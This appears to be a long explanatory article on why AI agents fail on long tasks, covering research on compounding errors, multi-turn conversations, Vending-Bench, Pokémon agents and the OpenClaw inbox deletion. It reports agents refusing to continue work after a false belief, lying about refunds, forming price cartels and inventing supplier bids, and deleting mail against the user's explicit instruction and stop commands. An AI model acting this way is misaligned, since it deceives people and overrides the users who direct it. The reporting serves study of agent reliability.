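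These models are now old, and live websites make the experiment hard to repeat exactly. But agents that go round in circles are still a concern. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, have the agent keep an explicit record of the current situation, of what it still has to find out and of what it still has to do. The scaffold then calculates a health score from the last few steps. For each of the two kinds of open item, $P$ is the share of items that have stayed open throughout, $S$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same situation recurs:

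$$H = 1 - \max\left[P \times \max(S, R)\right]$$

The outer maximum takes the worse of the two kinds. Suppose three of an agent's four questions are still open, eight of its last ten steps made no progress, and $R$ is 0.5. If its other open items are not as bad, $H$ is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. When $H$ falls to a set threshold, the scaffold restricts the next action, for instance by requiring new evidence on an open question.

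The method had the best overall results of those tested on LOCA-bench with each of the three models Luo and colleagues used. It could also help prevent early stopping if the agent wrote down "products after the first 100" as an open question, but an agent that mistakes the first page for the whole catalogue has no reason to do so.

### Search agents that give up

Agents that search the web also stop too soon, but in a different way. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested four open models on three sets of difficult search questions. The longer a search went on, the more often the agent gave up or submitted a wrong answer it was unsure of, long before its context window was full. On BrowseComp, the hardest set, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended this way.

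Question difficulty can't fully explain why long searches and failures occur together, because many of the failed runs on questions that a model usually got right ended in the same way. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were generally more likely to end this way. Prompting the agent up to twice to keep searching had almost no effect, reducing GLM-4.7's rate only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

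Removing the record of failed attempts worked better. The table shows how Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs ended, except for the 9% to 19% in each row that ended with a confident wrong answer.

| Scaffold | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer before the limit | Tool calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summary at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
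| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Subagents that return only their results | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Summarizing earlier nearly stopped the agent from giving up, but most of those runs then used up their 100 turns without an answer. Accuracy rose by about 12 points, and the agent made more than twice as many tool calls. Xia and colleagues therefore see context management mainly as a way to make the agent search longer. The best of the seven methods again depended on the model. Subagents worked best for Qwen3.5 but gave GLM-4.7 its lowest average accuracy.

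The researchers also ran each question eight times, discarded the runs in which the agent gave up or expressed uncertainty, and took the most common answer among the rest. With this filter, Qwen3.5 scored 62.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 52.7% when all eight runs voted. The filter depends on the agent recognising that its search has failed, so it would not catch the shop agent, which mistook 100 products for the whole catalogue and expressed no doubt.

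## Long chains of simple steps

An agent in a larger workplace has more text to read and more steps to carry out, so we can't tell from falling scores there which of the two is the cause. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, largely isolated the effect of having more steps. They gave the model the plan and every fact it needed, and made each step easy enough for even fairly small models.

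The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn then gives it one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total is 57. The next two words are worth −64 and −32, so the total becomes −39. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needs (their numbers), a wrong total points to a mistake in execution rather than in planning or knowledge.

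### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects an error. A chain of $H$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^H$. The horizon is the number of steps at which success has fallen to a chosen rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

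If each step succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.99$, the chance of completing every step falls to $s = 0.5$ after $\ln s / \ln p = -0.6931 / -0.01005$, or about 69 steps. Raising $p$ to 0.999 extends this horizon to about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

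When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times as long. Short tests can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast, which is the illusion in the paper's title. The last column shows that a user who needs the model to succeed 90% of the time is limited to chains only about 15% as long as those it completes half the time.

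These horizons are measured in dependent steps, not hours of human work. The formula also assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. That assumption fits a running total or a bank balance, but not an inbox agent, which can misfile one newsletter and still file the next 59 correctly.

### What size and reasoning changed

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models, which have 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first step. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its chains. By the formula, its average accuracy per step was at most about 95.5%.

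Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although most of the smaller ones started out just as accurate. The benefit of size didn't appear to level off, but each family had only three or four sizes, so the trend is uncertain.

The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty is therefore keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

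Reasoning made a much larger difference. Another test gave the model many words in a single turn and measured the longest list it could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The table shows four models that reasoned first and the accuracy per step that the formula implies for each.

| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
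|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 points in accuracy, but GPT-5's list is 18 times as long. All four models date from 2025, and current ones would probably handle longer lists. A model could in principle add a list in parallel instead of step by step, so the researchers also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut. The pattern was similar. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

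### Errors that breed errors

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversations went on. The cause could be the growing text or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's previous answers in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

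With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length hurt accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more mistakes even these models made. The histories were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. After a page of wrong sums, the likely continuation is another wrong sum, much as one use of bullet points may have led to the next in Gamage's conversations.

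Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their training rewards solving the task rather than continuing the text, and the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning also didn't refer to previous answers. The models may have recalculated the total from the words, which they could do only because all the words were still in the context window.

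Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the model to check its previous total before each step helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns worked well, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it lasted.

To see whether real agents have this problem, the researchers reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a useless search for other reasons.

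### The same request in pieces

A model's own output can mislead it after far fewer turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same request either all at once or in pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem comes in pieces, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds about one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would give three hours, and that wrong answer is then part of the conversation.

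The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per request, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message as a list. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores:

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
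| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The first two columns are close, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, and strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones. Much of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same request more than doubled, to about 50 points.

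Laban and colleagues think this happens because models guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer. Neither long text nor a long chain of steps explains it. Apart from the summaries, the tasks were short, and in a smaller experiment GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already had trouble when a request came in two pieces.

Results from one of their remedies support this. At the end of the conversation, the user restated every piece in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation evidently lowered its score by about 14 points. The full drop may be larger because, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper, a conversation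 gets the score of its best answer, and a request in pieces allows several attempts.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others, even though reasoning had prevented self-conditioning in the running-total test. That test supplied the whole dictionary at the start, so a model could recalculate the total. A model with only part of a request lacks the information to do this, and reasoning may only produce more elaborate guesses. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer than the others', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

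### Later versions of the test

Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code for the test, and several groups have built on it. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The problem has become smaller but persists. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

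The same researchers tested how the model's own replies affected its scores by replacing all but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. Tool calls improved by 22.3 points, but code got worse by 13.3, perhaps because the model lost useful drafts. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the change corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

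In 264 conversations, earlier replies were also replaced with "Acknowledged" repeated to the length of the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version. So the gain here came from removing the content of the earlier replies, not from shortening them.

In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untrained models lost at least 31% when requests came in pieces, and special training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. The weakness therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of such models. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task.

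### Many steps or a long text

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, tries to settle directly whether the number of steps or the length of the text makes agents fail. Three of the study's four artificial tasks supply a stream of operations. The model keeps several account balances up to date, follows a variable through a series of changes, or applies a series of edits to a short string. A program checks the final answer. Each problem has between 2 and 32 operations and comes in three versions:

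| Condition | What the model receives | Slope per doubling of steps | Odds of success left after each doubling |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 64% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | All operations in one message | −0.40 | 67% |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the chance of success. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with two operations, its success rate with 32 operations would be about 41% under the natural slope and about 20% under the compressed slope.

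Shortening the history made the decline steeper, though it should have slowed the decline if the length of the text were the cause. Putting everything in one message removed the long conversation but barely changed the slope, although scores were lower throughout. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline.

The fourth task is closer to real agent work. The agent follows a hidden chain of links and must call a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with two or four links, in 87% of runs with eight, and in only 13% with sixteen. No model scored above 33% with sixteen. But this task ran only under the natural condition, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

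The study has other weaknesses besides its artificial tasks. It has one author, and its nine models are mostly small or old, such as Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with no current flagship among them. The scores on the hidden-chain task are all consistent with just 15 runs each. Qwen2.5-7B's score on that task rises from 7% with four links to 33% with sixteen, which no compounding formula would predict. The text also describes eight of the nine models as near-perfect with two links, but the published scores show seven.

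Mittal describes the decline with the same formula as Sinha and colleagues, $p^H$, which fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so a constant $p$ is at best an approximation. The fall could come from self-conditioning, or simply from early mistakes carrying over into later balances, if the measure counts all those balances as wrong.

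The projection to well-known benchmarks is harder to defend. Using a mean accuracy per step of 0.61, Mittal predicts 42% success on tasks of eight steps, but the stated law gives

$$0.61^8 \approx 0.02$$

or 2%. At 100 steps, the law gives practically zero, while the published figure is 24%. No other constant would fix this, because 42% at eight steps requires an accuracy of 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986. Averaging separate curves for models that are nearly perfect and models that nearly always fail could produce such a slow decline, but the paper doesn't describe doing that. It also calls eventual collapse a mathematical certainty, which holds only if the agent never notices and repairs its errors.

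### What the shortened history left out

The main finding, that a shorter history made performance worse, doesn't depend on this projection. But the compressed condition removed information as well as length. Suppose an account starts at 100, and the model adds 40 but carries forward a balance of 130 instead of 140. With the full history, it can still find the original operation and correct the balance. Once that operation has dropped out of the recent history, the error is permanent. A similar problem arises if the carried-over state omits an account needed for a later question.

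The steeper decline may therefore come from lost state, meaning information about the task or its progress that the agent once had and no longer acts on. Mittal makes a similar point, noting that the compressed condition removes information the agent itself produced, and that this loss differs from failing to find a fact in a long document.

The running-total test supports this explanation because a shorter history helped there. The model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word, so cutting old turns removes past errors without removing anything it needs. In a document-search experiment, however, leaving out earlier messages made answers worse, because the latest message often lacked clues from the earlier ones. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, gave ten models questions in pieces and tested seven search methods. Answer quality fell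 by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one.

Mittal's results also don't show that long text is harmless. A set of 32 short operations fills only a tiny part of a million-token window, and no test in the study added irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same. Du and colleagues did roughly that with blank filler, and small models lost accuracy. The best evidence for a separate effect of step count is the padded condition, in which success fell at about the same rate without a long conversation, although each extra operation also made the message longer.

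A cleaner test would give the model a carried-over state that a program has checked, then vary the number of steps and the amount of irrelevant text separately. If success still fell as steadily with more steps, lost state could not be the reason.

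## Months of simulated work: a vending business and a video game

In the running-total and account-balance tests, the prompt specified every step. An agent that runs a business has to decide what to do each day, and it may not notice a mistake for weeks. Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested whether models can keep such work going in *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending business in which each task is easy.

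### A machine, $500 and a daily fee

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, orders stock by e-mail and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent stands in for a human worker who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from factors such as price, weekday, weather and product variety. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens.

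At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can keep information for longer by writing it to a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a database that it can search by meaning.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who didn't know the task played for five hours. The table shows some of the results.

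| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Mean day on which sales stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 | 71 |
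| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 | 65 |

Sonnet's mean is more than twice the human's score, but only three of its five runs made money. The lowest run ended at $476, the $500 starting sum minus 12 daily fees. The other losing run can't have ended above $500, so the three profitable runs must have averaged just under $3,400. A business owner who used this agent would have had a good chance of large profits, but also a substantial chance of selling almost nothing.

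A single human run can't show how much human results vary. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they repeated the task, but that is only a guess.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong on the expected arrival date in a supplier's confirmation. That morning, the agent assumed the goods had already come, although deliveries can arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, which caused errors because the goods were not in storage.

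Waiting for the arrival e-mail or checking the storage again later would have solved the problem. The agent had the tools to do both, so this was an omission error. It had also misunderstood a rule. It believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. With that false deadline approaching, the agent escalated:

| Message | What the agent did |
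|---:|---|
| 190 | Searched for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure |
| 193 | E-mailed an "Executive Team" about the coming collapse |
| 245 | Sent notice that the business was closing |
| 311 | Complained that the $2 fee continued after the closure |
| 359 | Reported the fee to the FBI as a financial cybercrime |
| 391 | Refused to continue because the business was "dead" |
| 1,076 | Returned an empty reply as the run ended |

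The simulation has no way to close the business, but once the agent had announced the closure, it treated the ordinary daily fee as evidence of theft. The scaffold kept prompting it to use its tools, but the agent did not resume work in almost 700 further messages. Its replies repeated the false claim, so the recent history contained more and more statements that the business no longer existed. This looks like the self-conditioning in the running-total test, although Backlund and Petersson didn't edit the history to check.

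Other models made the same first mistake and then failed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

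Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run. At message 245, it declared that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an e-mail it had already seen and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to fill the machine. It worked out that the goods had since arrived, had the machine filled and made some sales.

Notes offered little protection, because an agent also has to read them. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries on the scratchpad but never retrieved them, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason. The human used the scratchpad for supplier addresses and account numbers, which were needed for the next order.

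### Whether a full memory caused the collapses

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed when their 30,000-token context was full and the scaffold began dropping the oldest history. They compared the average day on which the scaffold began dropping history with the average day on which sales stopped.

| Model | Memory full | Sales stopped | Difference in days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
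| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two dates is only 0.167, so the paper concludes that growing input length can't be the whole explanation. But the low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation for the remaining eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and lowest net worth are also identical to the cent, so its row may represent a single run.

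A high correlation wouldn't show that full memory caused the failures either. A model that uses many messages per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit on earlier dates. Separating these effects would require the dates for each run rather than averages for each model.

The order of events is more informative. Haiku usually stopped selling before its memory was full, while Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. The amount of text the model sees stops growing once the memory is full, so a decline that starts weeks later can't come from growing length alone. It could still come from lost information, because the scaffold removes old material at every step once the memory is full. Losing a supplier's account details, for example, does no harm until the next order.

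In a separate test, GPT-4o mini ran the business with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory. The agents with more memory did worse, though they used the note-taking tools about as often as the others. This fits the evidence that extra text can hurt performance, but five runs per memory size is a small sample for such an erratic model. With 30,000 tokens, it increased its net worth in only two of five runs.

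When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day, so money pressure doesn't explain the inactivity.

### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so the results aren't comparable with those above.

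Scores have risen quickly. Anthropic reports a final balance of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, compared with the previous record of $5,478 by Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says this result came from a competition between agents, but TechFeed says it came from the single-agent version and reports only about $7,000 for Opus 5 in the competition. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has no section on the test. The result predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it may no longer be the record.

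Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 5 made 18% of that. The $63,000 figure is a calculation, not the result of a person playing through the year.

Poor business decisions now seem to lose the leading models more money than breakdowns do. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid about twice as much after negotiating and often left the machine mostly empty. In the competitive version, it priced its drinks well above its rivals' and kept the price up after sales had stopped. None of these mistakes resembles the closure notices and legal threats of 2025. However, the published scores are five-run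 averages, which can hide a breakdown in one run, so they don't show that breakdowns no longer happen.

Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, for example when resisting instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. This is a different weakness from believing a supplier's fraudulent offer, but both involve trusting text from strangers too much.

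Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated about a dozen overlapping files, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Andon Labs lists this as wasted time. Overlapping files could also let a false belief persist, because an agent that corrects a stock level in one file may later read the old level in another.

Memory may still have played a part. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max", where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and went through more than twice as many compactions. Andon Labs suspects that fewer compactions let the agent remember things for longer. But the amount of reasoning and the number of compactions changed together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that changing the effort made little difference for Claude Fable 5, which did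 worse than Opus 4.7 at every setting.

Dishonesty can also raise the balance, so it isn't a pure measure of memory or coherence. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds, and Opus 5 invented rival supplier bids while achieving its record result. An honest agent that remembered everything might earn less than a dishonest one.

### Playing Pokémon from summaries

Playing a video game tests similar skills and also requires navigation. In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and wins eight badges before the final battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in 406 hours, with a great deal of help from its scaffold. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the scaffold, and *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces that description and fills in some details. The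 right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each part of the scaffold does for the model.

| What the scaffold supplied | What the model didn't have to do alone |
|---|---|
| Selected data from the game's memory, partly laid over the screenshot | Work out the situation from the picture |
| A map that fills in as the player explores | Remember where it had already been |
| A summary every 100 turns, after which the old turns are cleared | Work with an ever-longer history |
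| A second Gemini instance that criticises the play every 25 turns | Notice its own errors |
| Separate Gemini instances for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | Solve these problems in the middle of everything else |

The last two rows don't fit neatly under model or scaffold. Gemini itself solved the boulder puzzles by working through sequences of moves in text, but the developer recognised that such puzzles needed separate treatment and gave them their own prompt.

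*Gemini 2.5* reports that even with this help, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond about 100,000 tokens, only about a tenth of the model's context window. Self-conditioning may be part of the reason. But the observation comes from one project, and the game also changed as the history grew, so it doesn't isolate the effect of context length.

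Shortening the history created a different problem, because errors entered the agent's notes and persisted there. For example, if the agent wrongly concludes that a cave has no eastern exit, the next summary may record this as a fact. The scaffold then clears the turns that might have exposed the error, and the agent has no reason to go east and check. The critic sees the same context as the player, so it may accept the claim too. Data from the game itself is more likely to correct the error, because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote earlier.

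Google also ran different Gemini models in the same scaffold and found that the choice of model strongly affected progress. This is the clearest evidence here that the model mattered, since the tools and summaries were the same. The comparison was based on hours, so Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited from its speed even though it needed more actions.

### Claude with less help

The Claude project uses a simpler scaffold. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the project the best test of progress in the underlying models, because similar projects give their models much more help.

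By that standard, models have improved substantially. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got as far as the third badge, according to the blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon*. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, and Opus 4.7 finished Red. The better models did not need an equivalent of Gemini's full set of aids.

The scaffold changed, though. *Claude Plays Pokemon* warned that the tools, and probably the prompts, had changed after the first broadcast. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* notes that Opus 4.7 could apparently press more buttons per turn than earlier models, so counting turns makes it look better than it was. The post estimates that it may have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Chance also affects the results. In this run, for example, Claude never had a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move for getting out of caves.

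An agent can also play better without remembering better. A reader commenting on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* points to vision as a major factor. An agent that mistakes a wall for a door will waste time even if its notes are accurate, and it may then record the mistake in them.

Finishing the game is still a real improvement. The extra button presses might not have helped an older model, which could have made more mistakes before looking at the screen again. Running Opus 4.6 in the newer scaffold would show how much the scaffold change contributed to progress in the last part of the game.

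## The deleted inbox and the loss of user instructions in summaries

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted mail belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her permission. Yue had connected her mail to the agent, which ran on her Mac mini. She blamed the deletion on a summary that left out her instructions.

### Yue's account

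The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so Yue gave it her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting email instead. The screenshots Willison describes show it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep.

Yue was following the agent's work on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

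Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. This is plausible because the instruction was only in the chat, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out, and the small inbox had caused no trouble. But it is still the user's account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents it that way. The news reports don't reproduce the summary, so readers can't check whether the instruction was missing.

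The agent's later apology also doesn't show whether the instruction was in its context window during the deletions. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent tells Yue, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer either way. Yue mentioned another possible factor. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

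OpenClaw had a safeguard for such cases. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it prompts the agent by default to write lasting notes shortly before compaction. If this step ran on Yue's machine, the agent either didn't save her instruction or didn't act on the note.

The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. She sent the stop messages during the deletion, so the compaction she blamed can't have removed them. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. PC Gamer cites a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" aborts OpenClaw's current task. Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and perhaps the software recognised only the word on its own.

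### A reproduction with 460 e-mails

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave a similar task to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The inbox held 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens. The scaffold compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt, known as Pi. The user asked for deletion suggestions and added "don't act until I tell you to." The delete tool didn't require approval, so the emails were safe only if the model followed that instruction.

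One of the sessions went as follows:

| Stage | What the model had to work from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | The request for suggestions, the rule about waiting, and a growing amount of mail | Read on and deleted nothing |
| Compaction | The full history and the prompt for a summary | Described the task as deleting promotional and spam mail, and left out the rule |
| After compaction | The summary and a message telling it to continue | Deleted 10 e-mails |

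The summary omitted the rule and turned a request for suggestions into a request for deletions. An agent that reads only this summary and is then told to continue has good reason to delete emails.

Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the rule requiring approval in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the rule.

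These figures are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions aren't independent. Wang and colleagues produced only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule, and continued each one with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." Timing might also affect the before-and-after comparison, because an agent later in the job has read most of the mail and might be more inclined to act.

A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers started from the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing rule evidently caused many of the deletions. In one of the 13 sessions that still had deletions, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

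### Measuring what survives

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, ConPACT, with 15 side constraints, ranging from "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" to a preference for metric units. They inserted each constraint into 50 histories of tool use, 50 of web research and 50 of ordinary chat. This gives 750 cases of each kind, each about 100,000 tokens long. In the main runs, the constraint came in the first user message.

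Retention is the share of summaries that still contain the constraint, in any wording. GPT-5.4 judged this, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model, given the summary, picks the permitted one of two possible responses to a new request. A model that knows nothing of the rule will still pick correctly about half the time, so the researchers also calculated an effective retention:

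$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{rule last}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

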